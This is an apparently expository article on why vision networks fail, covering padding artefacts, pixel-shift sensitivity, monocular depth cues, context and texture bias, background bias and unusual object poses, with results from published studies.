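Changing only the padding removed the band, which is much stronger evidence of the cause than a count of missed lights would be. The experiment shows less clearly how many lights the detector had missed because of the band. AP rose by 7.4 points at the 0.50 threshold but by only 3.0 at 0.20, where a loosely placed box still counts as correct, so much of the improvement came from better box placement rather than from finding more lights. Alsallakh and colleagues also note that zero padding, by far the most widely used method, can make training and inference as much as 50% faster than alternatives such as mirroring.

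### Why 225 pixels can be better than 224

Padding does more harm when a network applies it unevenly. For example, a layer can halve the width and height of its input by moving a 3×3 filter two pixels at a time, with one pixel of zero padding on each side. A 224×224 input becomes 226×226 with padding. Across each row, the filter takes 112 positions and covers 2 × 111 + 3 = 225 columns, so it never reaches the last one. The same happens vertically, so the calculation includes the zeros on the left and top but not those on the right and bottom.

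To use the padding on both sides, the filter must end exactly on the last padded column. If the input has width *h* and the output has width *n*, this requires:

h + 2 = 2(n − 1) + 3, and therefore h − 1 = 2(n − 1)

The width minus one must halve exactly at every such layer. With five halving layers, and *m* for the width of the final map, the condition becomes:

h − 1 = 2⁵(m − 1), or h = 32a + 1, where a = m − 1 is a whole number

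A width of 225 satisfies this condition, because 225 = 32 × 7 + 1. The maps shrink from 225 to 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8, and the padding is even each time. The usual width for training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is 224. At that width the maps shrink to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, and the padding is uneven at all five layers.

Alsallakh and colleagues found that in networks trained on 224-pixel images, the average filter near layers that halve the resolution was often lopsided. They retrained five image classifiers at 225 pixels by adding one row and one column of constant values, which gave the images no new information. The average filters became far more symmetrical, and accuracy rose slightly in all five networks.

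| Classifier | Accuracy at 224 × 224 | Accuracy at 225 × 225 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19% | 68.80% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93% | 70.27% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 73.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65% | 76.01% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.67% |

Gains of 0.3 to 0.6 points are small, but ImageNet isn't a demanding test of this fault because most of its objects are far from the border, whereas a detector has to work across the whole image. Mirrored padding did not fully fix the traffic-light detector's problems at the right and bottom borders. The team attributes this to an input size that still made the padding uneven.

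The rule for input size depends on how a network halves its maps. VGG, an older classifier, uses 2×2 windows without padding, so its input size must be a multiple of 32, such as 224. Any multiple of 32, such as 640, breaks the rule for a network that halves its maps with padded 3×3 filters.

### Other reasons for weak borders

Many detectors do worse near the edges of the picture, and padding may not be the only cause. In *Zone Evaluation*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculated AP separately for different zones, counting only the boxes whose centres lay in each zone. For GFocal, a convolutional detector, AP differed by 15.4 points between the innermost and outermost zones of Pascal VOC images. The central zone covers only 4% of the picture, but its high score raised the overall AP above the AP for the other 96%.

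Zheng and colleagues then tested whether object size explained the gap. Large objects are more common near the centre, but the gap remained when they compared objects of similar size. They also placed the test objects at regular positions on a black background, and moving an object towards the centre did not reliably improve its detection. They conclude that objects near the border differ from central ones in ways people don't notice, and that detectors learn the central kind better.

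This conclusion is compatible with the traffic-light result, because a narrow band where one detector fails can disappear in an average over a wide zone, and different networks have different artefacts. But it means that poor performance near the image border is not by itself evidence of a padding fault. The zero-image test and the map of scores by position are better evidence, and both need only access to the model.

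Attention doesn't remove the unevenness either. Zheng and colleagues found it in the transformer Deformable DETR too. *Towards Spatial Equilibrium Object Detection* (2023) compared six detectors and found an especially strong bias towards the centre in the transformer DETR and in Sparse R-CNN. If the training pictures are the main cause, changing the architecture wouldn't be expected to remove the bias.

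### Shifts of a pixel or two

Ideally, moving an object by one pixel would move a detector's box by one pixel and change nothing else. Engineers call this shift equivariance. A filter applied at every position has this property, but the network loses it when it keeps only every second value.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a small example with max pooling, a common step that divides a map into groups and keeps the largest value in each. Applied to pairs of values, it turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts one place to the left and the first value wraps around to the end, the pairs become (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the result is a uniform 1, 1, 1, 1. This is aliasing, which also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards when the camera takes too few frames to follow the spokes.

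A network with five layers that each halve the resolution is guaranteed to treat two positions alike only if they differ by a multiple of 32 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is true of one shift in 1,024. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested classifiers on pairs of images that differed by a one-pixel shift. When they cropped the images from larger photographs as in training, the top class changed in about 5 to 14% of cases, depending on the network. When they shrank each photograph and placed it on a black background, the figure approached 30% for some networks.

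Training usually includes randomly shifted copies of each picture, but Azulay and Weiss found that this teaches a network to ignore position only in pictures resembling those in the training set. For the most typical images, the chance that a one-pixel shift changed the class was close to zero, and for the least typical it approached 30%, even without a black background. A small shift is therefore unlikely to change how a network classifies a close-up of a dog's face, but it may do so when the same dog is at a distance among other objects. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) likewise describes shifted training copies as a partial remedy that doesn't fix the cause, which lies in the architecture.

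Azulay and Weiss also tested the cause directly by training a small network that never shrinks its maps. It was perfectly stable under shifts and about as accurate as a similar network with shrinking. This approach requires too much computation for large images. Zhang uses less computation by blurring the map before discarding values. In his example, blurring turns the two results into [0.5, 1, 0.5, 1] and [0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75], so the largest difference falls from 1 to 0.25. In ResNet-50, blurring raised the consistency of classification on shifted images by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points and accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

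Blurring can't guarantee stability, because a CNN also contains steps that cut off low values, and these can recreate the sharp differences the blur removed. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, a blurred and downsampled signal is 0, 4, 4, 0 in one position and 1, 6, 1, 0 in the other. Both add up to 8, but if the next step sets everything below 5 to zero, the totals become 0 and 6. In networks with blurring, a one-pixel shift with the black background still changed the class about 15% of the time.

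### The same effect in detectors

In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) tested three convolutional detectors on COCO. They made four copies of each image, shifted by at most one pixel, then used the labels to pick, for each image, the copy that gave the best overall AP and the copy that gave the worst.

| Detector | AP on unshifted images | Worst choice of shifts | Best choice of shifts | Gap |
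|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 |

These scores use an IoU threshold of 0.5. The gap from a one-pixel shift is as large as the differences between the detectors, which makes small leads on a benchmark look less meaningful. In a test on 100 images with shifts of up to 15 pixels, RetinaNet's gap reached 21.5 points. In one case, a detector labeled the same animal an elephant in one copy of the image and a cow in another.

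The gap suggests that many individual detections depend on chance alignment with the network's grid, while the average score barely changes. It doesn't mean that a one-pixel shift lowers a detector's score by five points, since no real camera would capture the worst version of every image, and the scores on unshifted images fall roughly midway between the extremes. Blurring reduced the gap for Faster R-CNN from 6.4 to 4.6 points. Manfredi and Wang report a similar reduction for RetinaNet, though the best and worst scores they list for it don't agree with that figure. Making CenterNet's output grid as fine as the image hardly helped.

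### Newer models

Larger training sets have made classifiers less sensitive to small shifts, but have not eliminated the problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated a slight turn of the camera by removing one column of pixels from one side of the picture and adding a new one on the other. A random one-pixel shift changed the predicted class for 5.5% of images with ResNet-50 and 2.4% with DINOv2, a transformer trained on a very large image collection. When an adversary could choose the shift, the figure for DINOv2 was 6.6%.

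DINOv2's features were less stable than its labels. Shifman and Weiss used the features to find each image's closest match among 1,300 pictures of the same class, and for 38% of the images, some one-pixel shift changed the match. The test is strict because many pictures in a class may be almost equally similar, but the result matters for detectors and segmenters that use such features as input.

Transformers can also be sensitive to small shifts because they divide an image into a fixed grid of patches. If the image moves by 3 pixels, every 16-pixel patch contains a different set of pixels, and each object is in a different place relative to the position codes. Michaeli and Soudry tested XCiT-Small, a transformer that classifies images. It was right on 82.0% of unshifted images, but on only 70.9% when they chose the worst shift of up to 6 pixels in each direction. They then built a version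 that filters at each step where aliasing could occur and uses a form of attention that preserves shifts. Its accuracy was 81.8% on unshifted images and 81.3% under the worst shift, but training it took 487 hours instead of 69.

These tests used circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. Such shifts are convenient to analyse, but cameras don't produce them. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) achieved perfect stability under circular shifts by choosing which values to keep according to their strength instead of their position. Such guarantees weaken under realistic shifts. Shifman and Weiss found that a network designed to be completely stable under circular shifts still returned a different nearest picture about one time in ten when an adversary could choose a realistic one-pixel shift. Michaeli and Soudry's model also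 remained more stable than the other transformers under realistic shifts, but it was not perfectly stable.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are similarly unstable. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted 560 images sideways by up to 16 pixels, again circularly. At least one shift changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of the images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 17%, although any single shift changed only 7 or 8% of the answers. Newer models have replaced both, and the questions came from a collection designed to be hard for such models, so the figures may not apply to current models or to ordinary questions.

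For segmentation, *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) still treats aliasing as a source of error. It measures aliasing errors separately from boundary errors. It tests its fix on convolutional networks and on Swin, a transformer that also shrinks its feature maps in stages. None of these 2025 studies repeats Manfredi and Wang's test on a current detector such as RF-DETR or YOLO26, so the size of the effect in those detectors is unknown.

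These failures matter more in use when they last. On a moving car, a light missed because of its alignment may be detected again in the next frame, as with other scattered errors. But if a fixed camera watches a place that lies in a padding band, every object there gets the same lowered score until the camera is moved. Failures on blank surfaces can also persist, because the blank area grows with every frame as a car approaches a white wall head-on.

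## Experiments with edited photographs: horizon, ground contact and context

A network's design limits what it can learn, but training determines which cues it uses. In a street photograph, a distant car appears smaller than a near one and also sits higher in the picture, so a correct output doesn't show which cue the network used. Researchers can separate the cues by editing one in a real photograph, leaving the rest of the picture alone and measuring how the output changes.

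### Distance from position in the picture

A depth network assigns a distance to every pixel in a single photograph, much as a segmenter assigns every pixel a class. If an obstacle doesn't appear in the network's output, a car that relies on it will miss the obstacle. In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested four depth networks, all CNNs, on driving scenes from KITTI.

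There are two simple ways to calculate the distance Z to an object in a single picture. The first uses the object's size. If its true height is H, its height in the picture is h pixels and the camera's focal length is f pixels, then:

Z = fH/h

The second uses the point where the object touches the ground. If the camera is Y metres above a flat road, the contact point is in row y and the horizon is in row y_h, counting rows downwards, then:

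Z = fY/(y − y_h)

When y is measured from the horizon, this becomes Z = fY/y. Unlike the first formula, which requires knowing what the object is, this one works for any object standing on the ground, provided the road is flat and the camera's height and tilt are known.

Take a focal length of 720 pixels and a camera height of 1.65 m, which are close to KITTI's. A car 1.5 m high and 20 m away is 54 pixels tall in the picture, and its wheels touch the road 59.4 pixels below the horizon. At 40 m, both figures halve. An editor can also change only one of them, so that the two formulas disagree:

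| What changes | Height of car in picture | Contact point below horizon | Distance from size | Distance from position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and position | 27 px | 29.7 px | 40 m | 40 m |
| Position only | 54 px | 29.7 px | 20 m | 40 m |
| Size only | 27 px | 59.4 px | 40 m | 20 m |

Van Dijk and de Croon made all three kinds of edited photograph. They cut out objects, mostly cars, and pasted them into empty parts of other KITTI scenes, such as a free lane, at up to three times the original distance. They then averaged the network's depth estimates over a flat part of the car's front or rear, so that the estimated length of the car wouldn't affect the result.

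When size and position changed together, three of the four networks estimated the distance well and the fourth overestimated it. All four could still estimate the distance roughly when only position changed, but none detected any change in distance when only size changed. The networks had different designs and training methods, so the reliance on position is not limited to one model.

### When the camera tilts

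A network that uses position needs the location of the horizon. It could find the horizon in each picture or work as if the camera always points the same way. Van Dijk and de Croon tested this on MonoDepth, one of the four networks, by comparing the true horizon in unedited KITTI pictures with the horizon implied by the network's depth map. The regression coefficient was 0.60, so when the true horizon moved by 10 pixels, the estimated one moved by about 6 on average.

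The horizon moves little in these pictures, and the laser measurements of its true position may contain errors. The team therefore also cropped each photograph at different heights, up to 30 pixels above or below the centre, to imitate tilting the camera by 2 to 3 degrees. In a first version of the study, covering only MonoDepth, van Dijk and de Croon give a coefficient of 0.71 for this test. The other three networks also underestimated the shift, and all four underestimated the angle when the team imitated a camera leaning sideways.

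If a bump tilts the camera by 0.8 degrees, the horizon moves by 10 pixels. With a coefficient of 0.71, the network corrects for 7.1 pixels and leaves 2.9 uncorrected. Assume, for illustration, that these 2.9 pixels simply shift the contact point. An obstacle at 20 m is 59.4 pixels below the horizon, and the shift makes this 62.3 or 56.5 pixels, depending on the direction of the tilt. The estimated distance becomes 19.1 or 21.0 m, an error of about 1 m.

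An obstacle 79 m away touches the ground only 15 pixels below the horizon. The 2.9-pixel offset changes this to 17.9 or 12.1 pixels, depending on its direction, and the distance estimate becomes 66 or 98 m. For a small offset δ, the error is roughly Z²δ/(fY), where Z is the distance, f is the focal length in pixels and Y is the camera's height above the ground, so doubling the distance quadruples the error.

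Van Dijk and de Croon confirmed that the estimated distances to obstacles changed with the cropping height, though they did not measure the errors in metres. Cropping doesn't change how far an object is from the horizon in the image, so the networks seem to rely more on an object's position within the frame than on its position relative to the horizon.

Changing the camera's height has a similar effect. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied detectors that use a single camera to place a three-dimensional box around each object. They trained a detector called GUP Net in a driving simulator with the camera at the height of a passenger car, then tested it with the camera 0.76 m higher, as on a truck. AP fell from 53.8 to 7.2 at a strict overlap threshold and from 76.5 to 41.0 at a looser one. With the camera 0.70 m lower, AP fell to 9.5 and 41.7 at the same two thresholds.

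Depth was the largest source of error. When the team replaced GUP Net's depth estimates with the true values, its strict score with the raised camera rose from 7.2 to 39.0. Raising the camera moves contact points down in the picture, so a network that relies on position should place objects too near, and GUP Net did, by 0.63 m on average. If the camera rose from 1.65 to 2.41 m, a network that used only position would place an obstacle 20 m away at 13.7 m, so GUP Net probably uses other cues.

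### Where an object meets the ground

MonoDepth missed some obstacles, even though the position formula doesn't depend on what an object is. When Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, the network's depth map showed flat road in their place. KITTI's training pictures contain neither kind of object, but unfamiliarity wasn't the whole explanation, because the network did detect triangles pasted into the road.

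To find out what the fridge and the dog lacked, the team first changed colour and texture across whole pictures. MonoDepth's average error was 12.4% of the true distance on the original pictures, 13.0% in greyscale and 12.8% with false colours. When the team filled each object with a flat colour, the error rose to between 19% and 24%. Colour therefore mattered little compared with differences in brightness within and between objects.

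Next, they removed parts of a pasted car. When they cut out the middle, the network still detected almost the whole car, apparently filling it in from the outline. When they removed the bottom edge, the network detected only the car's two sides, as separate thin objects.

The last test varied the brightness and thickness of a pasted shape's bottom edge on 60 backgrounds. A completely black edge at least 13 pixels thick gave a distance within 10% of the estimate for a realistic object. A white edge failed, even though it contrasted with the road about as strongly. A black edge also worked better than one with a realistic texture. The network needed a dark strip, and nearly every car in KITTI has one because of the shadow beneath it.

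When van Dijk and de Croon added a black shadow under the fridge and the dog, MonoDepth detected both, although it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors. This suggests that MonoDepth has a blind spot for obstacles without a dark lower edge, which might include pale objects under an overcast sky. Sorting KITTI's errors by class wouldn't reveal this blind spot. But the detailed tests of ground contact covered only MonoDepth, and the team couldn't tell whether this behavior came from KITTI's uniform pictures or from the design of CNNs.

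### Depth cues in later models

*How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* repeated several of the tests on DPT, a depth network that combines a CNN with a transformer. DPT still relied on the contact point but also made some use of size. It followed changes in tilt more closely than MonoDepth and detected the fridge when it had no shadow. DPT was first trained on a large set of pictures from many cameras, then on KITTI, so the improvement may come from the data rather than the transformer.

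Training sets have since grown much larger. According to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), the latest depth models learn from tens of millions of images. These models still depend on cues within the picture, and *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) found that depth illusions consistently misled current models.

Vision-language models also use height in the picture as a substitute for distance. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, looked for this in unedited photographs by sorting the depth questions of an existing test according to which object was higher in the picture. The farther object was higher in 80.9% of the questions and lower in 10.7%. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, answered 73.3% of the first group correctly but only 41.7% of the second. Its score on the two groups together is about 70% because the second group is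 so small.

More training on spatial questions did not reliably narrow the gap between the two groups. After two million extra examples, the gap grew from 22 to 37 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. For another small model, NVILA-Lite-2B, it shrank from 34 points to 3 on a second test.

Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, compared height with size, as van Dijk and de Croon had done. They asked eleven models which of two objects was closer, using rendered scenes and photographs of rooms for which a depth sensor supplied the answer. These are some of the results for the photographs:

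| Model | Correct when both cues agree with depth | Correct when size misleads | Correct when height misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 89.2% | 75.6% | 69.4% |
| InternVL3-38B | 87.5% | 70.8% | 63.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 86.9% | 64.1% | 52.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 86.2% | 53.1% | 46.5% |

Unlike the 2019 networks, these models also use size, but height in the image was the stronger influence in eight of the eleven. This may be because height is a better guide to distance in ordinary photographs. In the room pictures, the lower object was closer in 76% of the pairs that differed clearly in height, while the larger-looking object was closer in only 58% of the pairs that differed clearly in size. The rendered scenes allowed more extreme conflicts, and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B's accuracy on them fell from 98.6% to 7.4% when height was misleading.

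The models can answer wrongly even when their internal features contain the information they need. Zou and Marttinen averaged a model's internal features over each object, subtracted one average from the other, and trained a linear classifier to tell from the difference which object was closer. In rendered scenes where height was a misleading cue, this classifier was right 99.0% of the time for Qwen3-VL-8B, while the model's own answers were right 42.8% of the time.

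Strengthening this depth signal inside the model raised accuracy from 42.8% to 71.4%, so the signal can influence the answer. The gain was smaller on photographs where height was misleading, from 75.0% to 80.6%, and the same treatment lowered accuracy for two Gemma models. Even when a model's internal signal is correct, it may therefore be hard to make the model use it.

### Objects in the wrong place

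Pasting can also show how a detector's output for one object depends on the rest of the picture. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasted it at various positions in a picture of a living room. At several positions, a Faster R-CNN detector missed the elephant, and at one it labelled the elephant a chair. Adding the elephant also made the detector stop detecting a cup and some books in some versions, and change a chair's label to couch.

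The team saw similar effects with randomly chosen objects and scenes, and with five detectors that scored between 21 and 43 AP on COCO. To measure how common these effects were, they moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of 5 pixels and compared the detections with those in the original picture, ignoring detections of the pasted object. The score for each position is the sum of the IoUs between matching boxes of the same class, divided by the number of boxes in whichever picture has more.

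Suppose a detector finds three objects in the original picture. After the pasting, it finds two of them, with IoUs of 0.95 and 0.90, and misses the third. The score is 1.85/3 = 0.62. The team counted a position as affected if its score fell below a chosen threshold, so this position would count at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5.

| Positions included | Affected at threshold 0.5 | Affected at 0.7 | Affected at 0.95 |
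|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other object | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% |
| Pasted object covers no other object | 4.5% | 5.0% | 9.0% |

Much of the effect in the first row comes from the pasted object hiding others, which would make them harder to detect in any scene. More surprisingly, in the last row the detector's output for an object changed even though the pasted object covered none of it.

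Rosenfeld and colleagues think the main cause is that a detector's features for one object include information from its surroundings. They illustrate this with a partly hidden cat that the detector YOLOv3 labelled a zebra. The label stayed the same when they blacked out everything outside the cat's box. It changed to "cat" when they also blacked out everything inside the box except the cat. They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label changed to "dog". So pixels inside and outside the box could both change the label, at least for this cat.

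Non-maximum suppression may contribute. If the pasted object hides part of object A, the detector may stop reporting A, and a box for object B that A's box had suppressed can reappear. That box may suppress another, spreading the change across the picture. Detectors without non-maximum suppression avoid this chain, but interference between features could still affect them.

### Are the pasted edges to blame?

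A pasted object has an unnaturally sharp outline, and its lighting may not match the scene. A network may fail on the edited picture because it has never seen such edges, in which case the failure is weak evidence about real scenes. Rosenfeld and colleagues raise this objection themselves.

They also copied objects to other positions within the same photograph, which removes differences in camera and lighting and avoids combining kinds of object that never appear together in training. The detectors still made errors. In one picture, a detector labelled a copied cow's foot near a television as a "remote". But the copies also had sharp outlines, so this test answers only part of the objection. Cases where the copy did not overlap the objects whose detections changed also help, because its unnatural edges do not touch those objects, although the edges may still lie within the receptive fields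 used to detect them.

Van Dijk and de Croon have a better answer, because their first set of pictures serves as a control. It has the same pasted cars with the same kind of outline, but at the correct size and position, and most of the networks estimated distance well. Sharp outlines therefore can't explain why the networks failed to respond when only size changed. The fridge allows a similar comparison, because it had a pasted outline both with and without the added shadow. The tests of camera tilt involved no pasting.

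*The Elephant in the Room* has no comparison set with the pasted objects in places where they belong. Its percentages show that changes far from an object can affect its detection, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary photographs. The five detectors tested are also old, and newer ones may have different rates.

### Texture and shape

Editing a whole picture avoids the outlines that pasting in an object can leave. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another while keeping the first picture's main contours. In one example, the classifier ResNet-50 labelled a cat repainted with elephant skin as an Indian elephant.

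The team made 1,280 of these pictures from 16 classes, starting only with images that all four tested networks had classified correctly. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose a class. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's and between 17% and 43% for the other three networks.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. The team also tested whether this helped detection, by using differently trained versions of ResNet-50 inside Faster R-CNN:

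| Pictures used to train ResNet-50 | AP on Pascal VOC at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.7 |
| Repainted | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 75.1 |

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater use of shape. But the network trained only on repainted pictures relied strongly on shape and was no better for detection than the ordinary network, so more varied training pictures may explain part of the gain.

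Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so it covered more area than the shape, and that the "texture" often included contours from the other object. Participants also answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have steered them towards shape.

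Their own test weakens one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. To reduce texture, they smoothed the picture but kept strong edges. To disrupt shape, they cut the picture into squares and shuffled them, using a 3×3 grid to break up the overall outline and a 6×6 grid to break up the parts as well. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture, 83% with the 3×3 shuffle and only 28% with the 6×6 shuffle. With the 6×6 shuffle, people kept 76%, a ResNet-50 with a modern training procedure kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, kept 65%.

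Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older network relied mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. But by their own measures, a similar smoothing filter left about half of the texture, so 80% isn't the network's accuracy without texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares, as pasting does. Still, both studies found that older CNNs used an object's overall shape less than people might expect, and that different training could change the balance of cues. Both tested classifiers, so their percentages can't be applied to detectors or segmenters.

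### Familiar backgrounds

Researchers can test the effect of background without editing by comparing photographs of the same kinds of animal in different places. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a commercial image-recognition service that correctly labelled a cow on an alpine pasture with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, the service's five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

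For a systematic test, they used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take pictures when something warm or moving passes. They trained models on pictures from ten locations, then tested them on two sets of pictures, one taken at the same locations on other days and the other at nine new locations. All the locations were in the American Southwest, and the overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets.

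| Task | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the whole picture | 19.1% errors | 41.0% errors |
| Classifying a crop around the animal | 8.1% errors | 19.6% errors |
| Detection with Faster R-CNN | about 77 AP | about 71 AP |

Cropping out most of the background cut the number of errors by more than half, but the error rate still more than doubled at new locations. The background left in each crop may contribute to this difference, but it may not explain all of it, because new locations also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle. Using unedited pictures avoids artificial edges, but it means that several factors change at once.

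Detection worsened less than classification at new locations. The cameras usually took several pictures in a row, and when Beery and colleagues used the most confident detection from each series, AP was about 85 at both familiar and new locations. The remaining errors often involved small, dark, blurred or half-hidden animals. In single pictures, the detector handled such cases less well at new locations than at familiar ones.

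Adding more training pictures from the same locations helped little. The classifier correctly identified 80.6% of the crops from new locations when trained on a quarter of the pictures from each training location, and 83.4% when trained on all of them. Researchers still use these photographs to test wildlife classifiers in unfamiliar places, as in *WildIng* (2026).

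## Rendered and generated scenes: unfamiliar viewpoints

A cut-out pasted into a photograph always shows the side that faced the original camera. To test a detector on the underside of an overturned bus, researchers need either a photograph of that view or a three-dimensional model of a bus. The model is usually a mesh of small triangles covered with a picture of the object's surface. A program called a renderer places the mesh in front of a virtual camera, adds light and calculates the colour of each pixel.

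In a rendered scene, researchers can set pose, lighting and background one at a time, and they know the ground truth because they placed the object. The pose consists of six numbers, three for position and one each for yaw (turning left or right), pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) and roll (tipping sideways). An overturned bus at dusk is as easy to render as an upright one at noon. The main objection to such tests is that a model may fail because the picture looks artificial, not because the viewpoint is unfamiliar.

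### Random poses of a school bus

For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, including a school bus, a fire engine and a traffic light. They tested Inception-v3, a CNN that sorts pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When they rendered each object upright at three distances, turning it in steps of 30 degrees, the network classified 83.2% of the renders correctly, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet's photographs.

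They then chose poses at random, with any rotation and any position in the camera's view. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified only 3.09% of these poses correctly. Lighting made little difference, as accuracy on the median object varied by at most 2.29 percentage points between bright, medium and dark scenes.

The 97% failure rate is for random poses, and a classifier on the road would fail less often because most buses it sees are upright. The random poses also varied in distance, over a range of 28 units, while the ordinary views came from 4, 6 and 8 units away. An object 28 units away looks a seventh as wide as it does at 4. Most of the correct classifications were of objects near the camera, so small size may explain many of the errors.

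In a second experiment, Alcorn and colleagues tested the effects of rotation and distance separately. For each object, they took 100 poses that the network had classified correctly, then gave one of the six pose numbers 100 new random values while keeping the other five fixed.

| What changed | Wrong answers (median) | Smallest change that caused an error (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 69% | 10.3° |
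| Pitch | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the area of the object's box |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

Rotation alone therefore causes many errors. Some of the starting poses were probably already close to causing an error, which would make the smallest changes look more alarming than they are.

The team also searched for poses that would produce a chosen wrong label. Random search reached the label in 78% of attempts for the median pair of object and label. A more directed method estimates how the classifier's loss L, which is low when the network favours the chosen label, depends on each pose number w:

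∂L/∂w ≈ [L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)] / h

The program renders the object twice, with w slightly higher and slightly lower (*h* was 0.001), then moves w in the direction that reduces the loss. Alcorn and colleagues wrote each angle as a sine and a cosine, so there are nine numbers in all and each step takes 18 renders. After 100 steps, this method reached the chosen label in 92% of attempts. A third method used a renderer that supplies the slopes directly, but the slopes were noisy and the method succeeded in only 32% of attempts.

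### Do the failures carry over to other models?

For each object, Alcorn and colleagues tested two other classifiers on 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so these figures are weaker evidence of a shared blind spot than they seem. The labels are stronger evidence, because in 27.7% of its errors ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3, out of 1,000 possible labels.

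The team also tested the detector YOLOv3 on the 13 objects that it was trained to detect and recognised well in ordinary poses. It was right on 81.0% of a sample of poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, but on only 24.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified. Results varied greatly between objects. Among the misclassified poses, YOLOv3 recognised the umbrella in 67% and the school bus in 4 out of 1,350. The two models clearly tend to fail on similar poses, though distance may again account for part of the overlap.

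Training on unusual poses helped only with the objects used in training. When Alcorn and colleagues added misclassified poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training pictures, its error rate on new poses of the same objects fell to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it was still 89.2%.

### People and models on the same poses

Some random poses may hide so much of an object that nobody could identify it, and Alcorn and colleagues themselves consider classifying an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. Researchers can check this by testing people. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects without a background, first upright and then rotated. For each picture, people and models chose between the correct label and a wrong one.

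With unlimited time, people chose correctly for 98.9% of the rotated objects, so the pictures were recognisable. Together, the five vision networks made only one error on the upright objects, but the best network, SWAG, scored 70.1% on the rotated ones, where guessing would give 50%. The missing background can't explain this drop, because the upright pictures had no background either.

The choice of pictures put the networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues used another network, EfficientNet, to select the rotations. They chose 51 that it classified correctly and 45 that it got wrong, and took the wrong labels from its guesses. On the 51 that EfficientNet classified correctly, SWAG scored 82% and people nearly 100%, so the gap between people and networks is smaller on the fairer half of the test but still there.

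EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random poses in an earlier study that Ollikka and colleagues cite, far below Inception-v3's failure rate of 97%. The two tests used different pictures, so the difference between the networks may not explain the whole gap, but the 97% rate evidently doesn't hold for image classifiers in general.

Most of the vision-language models in the test, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude, also lost accuracy on rotated objects. Gemini 1.5 Flash handled them almost as well as people, scoring 97.7%, but the experiment doesn't show whether this was due to its training data or its design. All of these models have successors, so the scores reflect the state of the field in 2024.

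In another part of the experiment, people saw each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by half a second of flickering noise that interrupted further visual processing. Their accuracy on rotated objects fell towards the networks' level, while their accuracy on upright objects fell much less. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people need extra mental processing, and therefore more time, to recognise an object in an unusual pose.

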